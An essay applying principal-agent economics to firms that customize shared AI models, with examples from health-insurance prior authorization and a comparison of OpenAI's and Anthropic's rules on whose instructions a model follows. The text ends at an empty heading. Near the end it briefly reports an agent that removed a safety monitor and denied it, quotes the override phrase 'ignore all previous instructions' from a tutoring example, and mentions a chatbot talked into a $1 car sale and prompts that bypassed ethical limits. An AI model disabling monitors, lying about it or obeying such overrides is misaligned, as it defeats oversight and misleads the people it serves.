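# Does customizing an AI model give each firm its own agent?

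## Shared agents, exclusive agents and the layers of a customized model

Most organizations that use AI rent or download a general-purpose language model from one of a few developers and adapt it by writing standing instructions, training it further on their own examples, or running it on computers reserved for them. Economists who study agents that work for several parties at once find that each party usually gets less from the arrangement than it would from an agent of its own. How far that finding applies to AI depends on how much of the model a firm changes when it customizes its copy.

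In American health care, for example, a patient's insurer often has to approve an expensive treatment before the hospital gives it, a step known as prior authorization. If the insurer refuses to pay, the hospital can appeal. In January 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced tools for both sides of this process. For an insurer, Claude checks the patient's record against the coverage rules and proposes a decision for the insurer's staff to review. For a hospital, Claude uses records, policies and clinical guidelines to build a stronger appeal. Anthropic also supplies a template for prior authorization reviews that each organization can adapt to its own policies.

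Anthropic has customers on both the hospital and the insurer side. Banner Health, a nonprofit with 33 hospitals, gives more than 55,000 employees a Claude-based platform, according to Anthropic's *Banner Health battles physician burnout with Claude-powered AI platform*. Banner also runs a health plan with 1.2 million members, so it is on both sides itself. In July 2026 Optum, a sister company of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, said that it would use Claude too. Optum gave no details of the tasks at the time, as Becker's noted in *Optum partners with Anthropic*, so the two copies may never have handled the same patient's claim. But hospitals and insurers plainly have conflicting interests. The reporters Roy and S K found insurers using AI to catch bills they consider unwarranted while hospitals use AI to document the same services with codes that raise reimbursement. Most vendors of such tools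 serve only one side, according to a policy brief from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centered AI, but the developer of a general-purpose model doesn't have to choose.

An insurer and a hospital might run the same Claude model, each with its own prompt. Either each has its own agent, or they share one agent that has received two sets of instructions.

### Principals, agents and incentive power

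A principal is a party that rewards or instructs another party, the agent, to do something it wants done. Principals usually cannot watch everything an agent does, so they tie the reward to a result they can measure. Incentive power is how much the agent's reward rises when that result improves, as a fraction of what the improvement is worth to the principal. If a manufacturer earns $100 on each extra sale and pays its salesman $40 of it, the incentive power is 0.4, whereas with a flat salary it would be zero.

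An exclusive agent serves a single principal, who alone sets its rewards. A common agent serves several principals, each of whom sets its rewards independently. *Common Agency* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986), which gave the subject its general model, points out that principals who act together count as one. Stockholders disagree about what their company should do, but their procedures produce a single decision about the managers' pay. Similarly, a hospital whose forty departments disagree is one principal, provided it settles on one contract and one set of instructions.

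In Bernheim and Whinston's model, several principals announce their reward schedules at the same moment, without coordinating. The agent looks at all the offers and picks an action that no principal can observe. The action fixes the odds of various outcomes, which everybody can observe, and the payments depend on the outcome. In notation close to that of *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* (2026), principal *i* out of *n* promises a payment wᵢ(x) if the outcome is x, and the agent chooses the action a that makes this as large as possible:

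E[ w₁(x) + w₂(x) + … + wₙ(x) | a ] − c(a)

The first part is the total payment the agent can expect from that action, and c(a) is the action's cost to the agent. Only the total payment affects the agent's choice, so an extra dollar from the insurer for some outcome has the same effect as an extra dollar from the hospital, and a dollar added by one principal cancels a dollar taken away by another for the same outcome. When *n* is 1, the sum is a single payment schedule, which is the case of exclusive agency.

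Bernheim and Whinston proved that the combined schedule always gets the agent to take the resulting action at the lowest possible cost, but that action may not be the best one. Independent principals can reach the ideal outcome if cooperating principals could reach it without seeing the agent's work. This happens, for instance, when the agent does not mind risk or does not care which action it takes. Otherwise, independent principals generally do worse than cooperating ones. When the hidden action is effort, and more effort requires riskier pay, the agent works too little because each principal weighs only its own share of the gain against the full cost of encouraging more effort.

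### Choosing to share an agent, and having no choice

Parties come to share an agent in two ways. In delegated common agency, they each choose to hand decisions to the same agent. Bernheim and Whinston's example is wholesale trade, where manufacturers' agents sell the goods of several producers. In 1972 such agents handled $23 billion of American wholesale business. In intrinsic common agency, one party has the right to make a decision that affects others, who try to influence it. For example, a company decides how much to produce and pollute, and both the state and federal governments tax it. Similarly, a brand manager answers to a marketing vice-president and a financial vice-president, who both have a say in the manager's pay.

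The insurer and the hospital are in the delegated kind because each chose Claude and could have chosen something else. The analogy with sales agents is imperfect, though. Bernheim and Whinston mention that many manufacturers' agents refuse to serve two principals whose products compete directly, whereas Anthropic markets to insurers and hospitals on the same page.

The arrangement is also partly intrinsic, because once a firm has built its work around a model, the developer's next training decision affects the firm whether or not it asked for a change. The same decision affects patients, who never chose the model. Unlike the tax authorities in the textbook case, patients have no standing power to reward or penalize anyone for how a model reads their records. Unless a regulator or a court acts for them, they are affected parties but not principals.

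### The developer and the model are different agents

"The AI's incentives" can refer to two things, and a good deal of confusion comes from running them together.

One agent is the developer, which decides what to train for partly in response to revenue from many customers. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that nearly 2,000 customers pay Anthropic at least $1 million a year, and 250 of them pay at least $10 million. The five largest brought in about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Nearly half of revenue in the first half of the year came through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are also Anthropic's investors, suppliers and competitors. This is common agency on a large scale, in which the principals have very unequal influence and a single hospital system has little.

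A model of the developer as purely maximizing revenue is incomplete. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct materially affects and against a stated public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. It is hard to tell from outside how much this legal duty shifts any particular training decision.

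The other agent is the model, which receives no pay. Its reward is the score that a program or a person gives its outputs during training. The training procedure adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its behavior) to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Incentive power for a model means how strongly the score rises with the result somebody measures. These economic terms fit a little loosely, because a training score changes what the model is disposed to do, whereas a commission tempts a salesman who could act otherwise. Rewards also stop when training ends. A customer firm that writes a prompt is instructing the model, and the prompt works because the developer's earlier training rewarded following instructions.

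Customers often pay for AI by the token, a word or piece of a word, which gives the company that collects the fee an incentive to make answers longer. *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed* (2025) illustrates the confusion by concluding that this pricing gives AI agents themselves an incentive to write artificially long answers. The model writes longer answers only if the company trains or instructs it to, or if its scoring happens to favor length for some other reason. Moving a customer to a flat fee would immediately change the company's incentive but not the length of the model's answers.

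The word "principal" also causes confusion. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026), Anthropic's description of the values and behavior it wants Claude to have, uses the word for those whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. This definition doesn't depend on payment, so a person typing a question into a hospital's chatbot is a principal even if they have never paid Anthropic or its customer.

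A firm can gain power over the model without gaining any over the developer. Banner's chief technology officer said that "the real magic started as we honed prompt structures optimized for Claude." Those prompts change what the platform does for Banner's oncologists but don't affect what Anthropic trains into the next Claude. Conversely, one of the five largest customers could customize nothing and still press Anthropic to improve the model at some task.

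In *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, Stocker and Lehr (2025) use the term "shadow principals" for developers, platforms and advertisers whose aims may shape an AI agent while its user wrongly believes they have exclusive control. Their essay is conceptual and does not measure how often this happens. It is mainly about individual users, and they expect organizations with technical skill and data of their own to protect themselves better by customizing. But their point applies to firms at least in that a customized model has two principals from the start, the firm that instructs it and the developer that trained it.

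### The layers of a deployed model

How much each of the two controls depends on the layer.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text from an enormous body of writing. In post-training, the developer turns that text predictor into an assistant with set behavior. Askell and colleagues write that Anthropic's constitution plays a "crucial role" in training. Customer fine-tuning is further training of the finished model on one customer firm's material. The firm supplies either examples of good answers or a grader, which is a program or model that scores outputs. Fine-tuning starts from a reference model and often keeps the result close to it. A system prompt is standing text that the customer firm places before every conversation, and it does not change the model's parameters. Hosting refers to whose computers run the model. In a dedicated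 deployment, one customer has capacity or premises to itself.

| Layer | Who sets it | Shared with other customers? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The developer | Yes, by everyone who uses a model built on it |
| Developer post-training | The developer | Yes, by everyone who uses that version of the model |
| Customer fine-tuning | The customer firm picks the examples or the grader; the developer or host decides what kinds of training to offer | The changes belong to one firm; the reference model underneath is shared |
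| System prompt | The customer firm, within limits the developer has trained in | No |
| Hosting | The developer, a cloud company or the customer firm | Either; a dedicated copy can still have the same parameters as everyone else's |

Banner's customization, as Anthropic describes it, falls almost entirely in the bottom two rows. The hospital system wrote prompts, connected its own document stores, and ran Claude through Amazon's cloud inside its own environment so that patient data never left it. Anthropic mentions no further training. If an insurer did the same with the same version of Claude, the two organizations would have different instructions and different computers, but the model's parameters would be identical.

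The table simplifies in a few places. Firms on different versions of Claude share less than firms on the same one, although Anthropic writes one constitution for all its mainline models. Askell and colleagues say that some models built for specialized uses do not fully fit this constitution, so a developer's customers do not always all share the second row. The table also assumes a closed model, whose developer keeps the parameters to itself. Stocker and Lehr note that developers typically restrict what customers can modify in such models. With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, a firm with enough skill can redo the post-training itself, though it still inherits the pretraining.

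### Three classes of attribute

A firm does not need to control every layer if the layers it controls cover the attributes it cares about. An attribute is any property of the model's behavior that somebody cares about, such as accuracy, honesty or tone. It helps to sort attributes by who would reward them.

Some attributes matter to only one firm. The insurer wants determinations that follow its own coverage policy exactly, and the hospital wants an oncology summary laid out the way its physicians read it. Often two firms want opposite things from the same attribute, such as how generously the model reads an ambiguous record. Bernheim and Whinston show in a corollary that when a shared agent's principals have exactly opposed interests and the agent dislikes risk, their rewards cancel and the agent does what it would have done for flat pay. An insurer and a hospital are not exactly opposed,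 since both save money when paperwork goes faster. But they are nearly opposed on generosity, and a developer that sells to both has little commercial reason to train the model toward either. Customization looks most promising for such attributes, because it moves the choice to a layer that only one firm sets.

Every customer values certain other attributes, such as not inventing lab results and calculating dosages correctly. Anthropic advertises its models' scores on medical calculation and on avoiding factual errors. Banner's technology chief said Anthropic's focus on safety was one reason for choosing it, at a time when models invented facts more often. The remark comes from Anthropic's own marketing, but the concern is a common one. An improvement like this in the shared layers helps every customer, including those who did nothing to bring it about.

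The third class consists of attributes that no customer rewards. Suppose the insurer's reviewer asks whether a record meets one criterion for a treatment. It does not, but it shows that the patient qualifies under another. The patient would want the model to mention this, but an insurer that checks only whether the model answered the question correctly won't notice if the model leaves it out. Or suppose the insurer's copy and the hospital's copy misread an unusual abbreviation in the same way, so the appeal repeats the mistake behind the denial. Each firm measures its own copy's accuracy, and neither pays for the two copies to make different mistakes.

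An attribute in this third class may still get attention, because the developer is also a principal of the model and can train for things that no customer pays for. Askell and colleagues, for example, ask Claude to give weight to the interests of third parties who are not its principals. An attribute is therefore neglected only if somebody cares about it but no principal, including the developer, measures and rewards it. An attribute can also stop being neglected. If a regulator began auditing how often insurers' models pass over grounds for approval, insurers would soon have a reason to measure it.

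## What the economic model predicts when each firm gets its own agent

If ten firms share an agent and then each gets its own, economic theory predicts fairly exactly how an agent's incentives change. The change depends on who values the attribute in question, and the prediction rests on a few assumptions that fit AI badly.

### From one principal to several

In his Princeton lecture notes *Incentives for Effort* (2009), the economist Avinash Dixit starts with one principal and one agent. The agent puts effort x into a task. The principal can't see x, only a result equal to x plus random noise with variance v. The principal pays a fixed salary plus a bonus of s for each unit of the result. Effort costs the agent ½kx², so each further unit costs more than the last. The agent also dislikes uncertain pay, and needs an extra ½αvs² in salary to accept a bonus rate of s, where α measures the strength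 of that dislike.

The agent works until the next unit of effort would cost as much as the bonus it brings, which happens at x = s/k. The principal sets the salary just high enough to keep the agent from leaving, so it ends up covering the cost of effort and the compensation for risk. If a unit of the result is worth p to the principal, it keeps

p·s/k − s²/(2k) − ½αvs²

(less whatever the agent could earn elsewhere), and this is largest when

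s = p / (1 + R), where R = αvk.

The best incentive power, meaning the share of extra output paid to the agent, is 1/(1 + R), where R is risk aversion times noise times the cost of effort. An agent that doesn't mind risk has an R of zero and gets the full value of what it produces. If R is 1.5, the best choice is to pay a salesman $40 of every extra $100.

Dixit then adds a second principal. Each principal cares about one of two results, but both can see both results and can attach a bonus or a penalty to either. The agent responds only to the sum. Write S for the sum of all the principals' rates on one result, sᵢ for principal i's own rate, and bᵢ for what a unit of the result is worth to that principal. If principal i raises its rate a little, it gains bᵢ on each extra unit of effort and pays its own rate sᵢ on it. It also has to compensate the agent for the added risk, which depends on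 the total rate S. The best rate balances the two sides:

bᵢ = sᵢ + R·S

Dixit works this out for two principals, but the same condition holds for any number. Adding it up over n principals gives P = S + nR·S, or

S = P / (1 + nR)

where P is what the result is worth to all of them together. If only one principal values the result, P is just p, and the bonus has fallen from p/(1 + R) to p/(1 + nR).

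A principal with no interest in a result has a bᵢ of zero, so its best rate is −R·S, which is a penalty. With two principals, an R of 0.5, and a result worth 1 to one principal and nothing to the other, the interested principal offers 0.75, more than the 0.67 it would offer an agent of its own. The other principal imposes a penalty of 0.25, so the agent's combined rate falls to 0.5.

Dixit explains the penalty as a cheap way to make the agent work less and accept a lower salary, but it may be easier to think of it as insurance. The second principal pays the agent a bit more when the first principal's result is bad and a bit less when it is good. This makes the agent's total pay vary less, so the agent accepts a lower salary. The agent also works less hard on the first principal's result, but the second principal doesn't mind. When the agent is indifferent to risk (R = 0), it has no use for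 this insurance and the penalty disappears.

A principal also needs information to impose penalties. If neither principal can see the other's result, or neither may tie pay to it, the interested principal's condition becomes p = (1 + R)·s, and the bonus returns to p/(1 + R) even though the two still act independently. Dixit doubts that the principals' information would stay separate in practice, particularly in politics, where the public, the courts and the media all watch the same officials. *Incentives in Common Agency* proposes instead that principals monitor the agent only under certain conditions. This gets them to coordinate, but only if the agent's dislike of risk falls fast enough as it grows richer.

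### Ten firms and three kinds of attribute

The table gives the total bonus rate on an attribute when there are ten firms, R is 0.5, and the attribute is worth 1 per unit to each firm that values it. The third column applies if no firm can penalize work on attributes it has no stake in.

| Who values the attribute | One shared agent | Shared agent, no such penalties | Each firm's own agent |
|---|---|---|---|
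| One firm | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| All ten firms | 1.67 | 1.67 | 0.67 |
| One firm wants more of it, another wants less | 0 | 0 | 0.67 in opposite directions |
| No firm | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the top row, the interested firm offers the shared agent 0.92, but the other nine firms take back 0.083 each, or 0.75 in total, leaving a net incentive of 0.17. If the firm has its own agent, the incentive is four times as large, which is the standard argument for exclusive agency.

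When all ten firms value the attribute, each adds a rate of only 0.17 because it can count on the others to contribute. Their combined rate is 1.67, which is a quarter of the 6.67 they would offer if they decided together, but two and a half times what a single firm would offer its own agent. Incentive power has fallen to 0.17, as in the top row, but it is now a fraction of a value ten times as large. The shared agent also does the work only once. With k set to 1, its effort costs 1.4, whereas the effort of ten separate agents would cost 2.2 in total and give each firm a smaller improvement.

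If four of the ten firms value an attribute, a shared agent and an exclusive one give the same incentive, 0.67. If five or more value it, the shared agent gives the stronger incentive. As the total number of firms grows, the share of firms needed to break even approaches R/(1 + R), which is a third here. These results assume that firms with separate agents don't pool their money. If they did, they would count as one principal.

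The opposed firms in the third row offer +1 and −1, which cancel for any value of R. In the bottom row, dividing zero by a smaller number still gives zero. Exclusive agency can only strengthen a reward that some principal already offers. A firm that never measures whether its model mentions other grounds for approving a treatment won't start measuring this just because the model is its own.

### Do customers penalize a developer for serving others?

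The difference between the second and third columns comes entirely from penalties, and it's hard to find anything like them in the AI market. A hospital system usually pays Anthropic by the token. It doesn't pay less when Claude gets better at an insurer's paperwork, and it can't see how well Claude performs for the insurer. A customer could demand exclusivity or threaten to leave over a rival's contract, but that seems uncommon.

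So the third column is more realistic for developers, and in that column a shared agent gives at least as strong an incentive as an exclusive one, unless the firms disagree about what they want. If m firms value an attribute and the others ignore it, the total rate is m/(1 + 0.5m), which is 0.67 for one firm and rises with m. The dilution in Dixit's formula therefore gives a firm little reason to want its own model. Firms can still free-ride on attributes that everyone values, because free-riding doesn't depend on penalties, but giving each firm its own agent makes things worse in that row.

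Risk aversion also fits this case poorly. An AI model has no salary and cannot quit, so nobody has to compensate it for risk. If R is zero, S equals P and nothing is diluted. The developer is a company with investors and large debts, so it may be somewhat averse to risk, but its R is unknown.

Dilution can occur without risk aversion. *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* derives a nearly identical formula for an agent that is indifferent to risk but whose total pay can never fall below zero. A principal then can't recover the agent's gains by cutting its salary, so every bonus leaves the agent with some surplus. If the cost of effort rises with the d-th power of effort, the total incentive is P/(1 + n(d − 1)). With squared costs this is Dixit's result for R = 1, so the incentive for a result that one principal values is 0.5 with an exclusive agent and 0.09 with an agent that has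 ten principals. A company that customers can pay but not fine seems closer to this agent than to a risk-averse salesman. But the same objection applies, because principals with no interest in a result also set negative rates on it in this equilibrium.

Two sources of dilution remain even without penalties or a dislike of risk. One is limited effort. A developer has only so many researchers, chips and training runs, so if ten firms want ten different improvements of equal value, each will get roughly a tenth of the developer's attention. The other is conflict, as in the third row of the table, where no single setting suits both firms. Both arguments rest on how developers work, not on measured effects, but they match the definition of the problem in a paper on AI systems in which one model delegates to others. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) requires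 only conflicting goals and hidden information, not pay. For example, a sub-agent with its own prompt, tools and chain of reasoning may obtain information relevant to the task that its principal never receives.

Limited effort is a weaker argument for customization than it seems, because a firm that trains its own copy of a model has less money to spend on training than a developer does, even though it doesn't have to share that copy's effort with other firms.

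### When tasks compete for the agent's effort

So far, we have assumed that effort on one task makes another neither harder nor easier. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied what happens when effort on one task does affect the other. Their leading example is the proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics expected teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests did not measure. In 1989, a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave her students the answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating. Similarly, a factory worker paid by the piece may produce more goods of lower quality, or wear out the machines.

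Pay for a measured task both encourages work and directs the agent's attention. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that their analysis doesn't depend on risk aversion. It is enough that the principal can't observe some of what it values. This makes their multitask result easier to apply to AI than Dixit's dilution result.

Dixit's notes contain a version of the same effect, which extends to the ten firms. Suppose k is 1 and each unit of effort on one task raises the marginal cost of every other task by 0.5. Compared with what it would do if no task were paid, the agent then cuts effort on an unpaid task by half the combined increase in its effort on all the others. If the shared agent has ten tasks paid at 0.17 each and one unpaid task, its effort on the paid tasks rises by 0.56 in total, and its effort on the unpaid task falls by 0.28. An exclusive agent with one task paid at 0.67 and one unpaid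 task raises its effort on the paid task by 0.89 and cuts its effort on the unpaid task by 0.44.

On these figures, exclusive agency is worse for neglected attributes. But the comparison is fragile because it holds the bonus rates fixed, although principals would change them once tasks compete, and it gives the exclusive agent only two tasks.

| Agent | Loss to an unpaid task at the earlier rates | Loss after principals adjust their rates |
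|---|---|---|
| Shared, ten paid tasks, one unpaid | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| The same, without penalties | 1.11 | 1.31 |
| Own, one paid task, one unpaid | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| Own, one paid task, ten unpaid | 0.11 | 0.13 |

If the exclusive agent keeps all eleven tasks and its firm pays for one of them, each of the ten unpaid tasks loses only 0.11, because the cut is spread across them, but the total loss is 1.11. This version probably describes a customized AI model better, since the model still has the abilities other customers wanted when one firm starts training it on its own examples. In other cases, improving a measured attribute comes mainly at the expense of one other attribute, and the version with two tasks is closer. For instance, if an insurer scores its model for short answers, completeness is most likely to suffer.

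The second row matters more. Penalties between principals keep a shared agent's incentives weak, and weak incentives draw little effort away from any task. Without the penalties, the shared agent has full-strength incentives on ten tasks, and the unpaid task loses more effort than it would under either kind of exclusive agent. So if customers don't penalize a developer for serving others, an attribute that nobody rewards may do worst in the shared model. We can't tell from the theory alone whether customization protects or harms such attributes.

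When an exclusive agent has two tasks and its principal can measure only one, the best rate depends on how much the principal values the unmeasured task. The best rate is 0.73 if the principal values only the measured task, 0.36 if it values both equally, and zero if it values the unmeasured task twice as much as the measured one. In the last case, the principal should pay a flat salary, even though it has a usable measure of one task. Holmstrom and Milgrom set out to explain why real employers pay fixed wages far more often than the older theory predicted.

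So a firm with its own agent may still want weak incentives. In sales, independent representatives are common agents, and a manufacturer's own staff are exclusive ones. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this idea to explain why electronics firms tended to employ their own salespeople when parts of the job were hard to measure. They argue that such firms gain from exclusivity because they can keep salespeople from spending time on other companies' products without paying high commissions.

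They also recommend dividing jobs by how easy the results are to measure. One worker should get the easily measured tasks and strong incentives, and another should get the rest. A firm can do this more cheaply with AI than with people. It could train one copy of a model hard on extracting billing codes, where the firm can check every answer, and leave a second copy untouched for work the firm can't score well.

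Whether attributes of an AI model compete at all is an empirical question. A model doesn't get tired, and its closest equivalent to a cost of effort is the penalty many fine-tuning methods put on moving away from the reference model. Attributes can also help each other. Training a model to read records more accurately might well make it better at noticing things nobody asked about. In the two-task example, if more effort on the paid task lowers the marginal cost of the unpaid one by 0.5 instead of raising it, the loss of 0.44 becomes a gain of 0.44.

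### When two biased principals beat one

Dixit's comparison takes the principals' values as given, so stronger incentives are better by definition. They may not be better if the principal wants the wrong things. Costa, Ferreira and Moreira (2005), in *Biased managers, organizational design, and incentive provision*, compared a hierarchy, where an employee answers to one manager, with a matrix structure, where the employee answers to several. They found that the hierarchy is better when managers' biases are small, and the matrix when they are large. Carrasco (2010), in *Common Agency, Organizational Design and the Hold-Up Problem*, summarizes this result as competition between the principals offsetting their individual biases.

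Dixit's formula illustrates the trade-off, although Costa and his co-authors' model may differ in detail. Suppose a company values two results at 1 each, and R is again 0.5. The ideal bonus rate is 0.67 on both. A manager who overrates the first result by half and underrates the second by half will set rates of 1.00 and 0.33. If the employee instead has two managers with opposite biases and equal influence, both rates are 0.50, which is balanced but too weak. After the costs of effort and risk, the company gains 0.50 with one manager and 0.625 with two. If each bias is only a tenth, the company does better with one manager, gaining 0.66 rather than 0.625.

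Banner Health is an example, since it runs both hospitals and a health plan. If each side trains its own copy of Claude, each copy may lean toward that side's idea of a complete record. A single copy working for both would be less useful to either side, but it might serve Banner as a whole better. An independent insurer and an independent hospital have no common owner to make that comparison. Patients and regulators would have an interest in the balance, but neither group decides whether the two firms customize.

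Carrasco's own model shows that several principals can even provide stronger incentives than one. A contractor works on two public projects and knows more than the government about what they should cost. A single regulator tolerates high costs on both, because demanding low ones would leave the contractor a large profit from its private knowledge. If two regulators each handle one project, they compete for the contractor's attention and costs fall. The contractor also keeps more of the profit, so it has more reason to invest in its abilities beforehand. The same incentive affects who will pay to adapt a model. Each regulator pays the contractor based only on the cost of its own project, so Dixit's penalties can't arise.

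### A separate action for each principal

In Bernheim and Whinston's general model, the agent takes one action that affects every principal. This assumption fits developer post-training but not customer fine-tuning, which changes only one firm's copy of the AI model.

Bhaskar, Pyne and Saxena (2026), in *Contracts with Cooperating Principals*, study an agent that takes a separate action for each principal. The agent's total cost is the sum of the costs of these actions, and the results are independent of one another. Under what they call a separable contract, each principal pays only for its own result. The agent then treats every relationship as if it were the only one, so each principal gets exactly what it would get from an exclusive agent, however many others there are. If fine-tuning fits this description, a firm can rent the same reference model as everybody else and still have its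 own agent, as far as the fine-tuned behavior goes.

Principals can gain less by contracting with an agent separately than by cooperating. In an example from Bhaskar and his co-authors, two identical principals share an agent. For each principal, the agent can make no effort and succeed a third of the time, or work at a cost of 1/18 and succeed half the time. Each success is worth 1. Separately, neither principal can do better than an expected gain of 1/3. But if they share their results and pay the agent 4/5 only when both succeed, the agent works for both, and their combined expected gain rises from 2/3 to 4/5. In extreme cases, two cooperating principals can gain almost n times as much as they would separately, where n is the number of actions the agent can choose from.

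This seems to contradict Dixit, who attributes the damage to principals seeing each other's results. Unlike Dixit's, these principals maximize their combined gain and use contracts that pay for combinations of results. Bhaskar and colleagues point out that the benefit vanishes with linear contracts of the kind Dixit uses. Bhaskar and colleagues also report a case in which sharing helps principals who don't cooperate. In *Information alliance in common agency* (2026), Lima and co-authors found that, with two principals, two actions and two outcomes, each principal prefers to tell the other how its own project turned out.

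Two hospitals that fine-tune their own copies of a model could share their results in this way, for instance to find out whether a model that fails on one hospital's records also fails on the other's. This would reward or penalize the vendor that adapts the model, not the model itself.

Bhaskar and his co-authors assume that the agent can work as hard as it likes for every principal at once, and they leave agents with limited total effort for future research. The assumption is reasonable for fine-tuned copies as long as each firm buys its own computing time. It fails once firms need the developer's engineers or need the developer to fix something in the reference model.

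Some theory also addresses how a shared layer and a private layer might fit together. *Decomposing Common Agency* (Feng, 2026) studies an agent with private information, such as a consumer who knows their own tastes, rather than one with hidden effort. Each principal offers a menu, and the agent picks from all of them. Feng shows how to treat each principal's choice of menu as an ordinary single-principal problem by including the rivals' offers in the agent's preferences. The principals still affect each other, because changing one menu changes what the agent wants from the others.

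In one kind of equilibrium, one principal offers a few broad options and the other gives the agent complete freedom within each. Feng compares this to a franchiser that picks from a few store formats while franchisees adjust prices and products locally. A developer that offers a handful of models for customers to adapt is similar, although Feng doesn't discuss AI and the roles don't match exactly.

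If principals care about each other's outcomes as well as their own, Feng's method needs extra assumptions about how the agent chooses, which rational behavior alone doesn't guarantee. Two hospitals in different states may be nearly indifferent to each other's outcomes. An insurer and a hospital that handle the same claims are not, because every improvement in the hospital's appeals makes the insurer's denials harder to defend, even if their copies of the model share nothing.

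## How far a system prompt makes the model the customer's own

The cheapest way to adapt a model is to write instructions for it. *AISPA* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), an audit of commercial products, calls the system prompt the main tool for turning a general-purpose model into a specific product.

The firm writes the system prompt once. Whenever somebody sends a message, the firm's software puts the prompt in front of the conversation so far and labels each part with its source. The model processes the whole sequence, adds one token to the end, and repeats this until the reply is complete. The prompt doesn't change the model's parameters, so if the firm deletes it, the firm's next conversation starts with the same model every other customer has.

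The model follows the prompt only because the developer trained it to, so the customer firm is like a business directing a temporary worker whom an agency hired and trained. In the economic models, a principal who cares more about a result can pay more for it, but a firm that writes a prompt can only state its wishes more forcefully. Some of the prompts that Lin and colleagues collected do this with capital letters and the word "IMPORTANT".

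A few lines in a system prompt can greatly change a model's behavior. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) recounts how the chatbot Grok adopted racist personas in July 2025, which its developer, xAI, blamed on unauthorized changes to the system prompt. Within a week, xAI deleted a line encouraging well-supported but politically incorrect claims, put a similar line back, and then added one telling Grok not to rely on the stated beliefs of Elon Musk or xAI.

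### The order of authority

OpenAI publishes its rules about whose instructions its models should follow in a document called the Model Spec. OpenAI calls a customer firm a "developer" and reserves "system message" for text that OpenAI adds, so a firm's system prompt is a "developer message" in the Spec. The table shows the order of authority in the October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025).

| Level | Where the instructions come from | Who can override them |
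|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI, through the Spec and its detailed policies | Nobody |
| System | OpenAI, through the Spec or messages it adds to a conversation | Only OpenAI |
| Developer | The customer firm, plus some defaults in the Spec | OpenAI; the firm can also change the defaults |
| User | The person using the product, plus some defaults in the Spec | OpenAI and the customer firm; the user can also change the defaults |
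| Guideline | Defaults in the Spec | Anyone above, even by implication |

A user who asks the model to talk like a pirate implicitly overrides the guideline against swearing. Web pages and the output of other programs have no authority unless someone higher up grants it.

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized the Spec around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most rules are still defaults that customer firms and users can change. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compares the new text with the old in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and concludes that the order of authority is fundamentally the same and that the absolute prohibitions, which OpenAI calls red lines, have not changed. However, one rule, which tells the model to limit the side effects of its actions, such as deleted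 files, went from a root-level duty to a user-level default, so an explicit instruction can now override it.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude (Askell and colleagues) has a similar order, with Anthropic first, then customer firms (which it calls operators), then users. It compares an operator to a fairly trusted employer. Claude should follow even an odd instruction if a legitimate business could plausibly have a reason for it, but be more cautious the more harm the instruction could do. The order isn't strict, because users have some protections that an operator can't remove.

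| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What a customer firm may do | Give the model a role, restrict its topics, and change its tone and format; override defaults on truthfulness and objectivity, but only explicitly | Give Claude a persona, restrict its topics, and change its default behavior; widen or narrow what users can change |
| What it may not do | Use the model for mass surveillance or weapons of mass destruction; have it reproduce a copyrighted book in full | Unlock help with mass-casualty weapons; turn Claude against the users it is serving |
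| What users keep | Protection from targeted manipulation and exclusion, and a commitment to privacy | Being told what Claude can't help with; safety information when a life is at risk; an honest answer if they sincerely ask whether they are talking to an AI |

OpenAI also promises people who use its own products, such as ChatGPT, easy access to safety-critical information and the ability to learn the important rules behind the model's behavior. It encourages customer firms to do the same but doesn't require it. OpenAI expects firms that restrict their users too much to lose business, and points out that anyone can use ChatGPT instead.

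That argument works reasonably well for a recipe app but badly for a patient whose insurer uses an AI model to review claims, since the patient can't easily change insurers and may not know about the model. The model's user is the insurer's reviewer, so most of the protections in the bottom row don't cover the patient, who has the most at stake.

### When instructions conflict

In one example OpenAI uses to illustrate its rules, a firm sets up the model as a math tutor that gives only hints, and a student tells it to ignore all previous instructions and solve the problem. The model should keep giving hints. In another example, a user orders a car dealer's chatbot to sell a car for $1, and the chatbot should refuse. A real dealership's chatbot agreed to sell a $76,000 vehicle for $1, which Lin and colleagues attribute to missing constraints on its behavior.

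It is harder to say how often models handle such conflicts correctly. Neumann and colleagues note that model developers rarely report systematic evaluations of how well their system prompts work. OpenAI does test its models against the Spec and finds broad improvement over time, although a small part of the gain comes from judging older models by newer rules. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains why the models still fall short. Training can lag behind the Spec or accidentally teach something that contradicts it. Training also can't cover every situation, and a model that gives the right answers in training for the wrong reasons may behave differently elsewhere. The last two problems matter most to a customer firm, because the developer has probably never trained the model on that firm's prompt.

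OpenAI's own controls also fail sometimes. Constantin mentions that in October 2026 the company disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

The customer firm may be legally responsible for what its customized model produces. After a customer service chatbot invented a refund policy, a tribunal ruled that the company had not taken reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate. A Shanghai court sentenced two developers of an AI companion app to prison for writing prompts that bypassed the model's ethical constraints. Lin and colleagues interpret the ruling as placing responsibility on whoever controls the system prompt. The case also suggests that prompts can sometimes bypass limits that the model's developer trained into it.

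### What the model does where the prompt is silent

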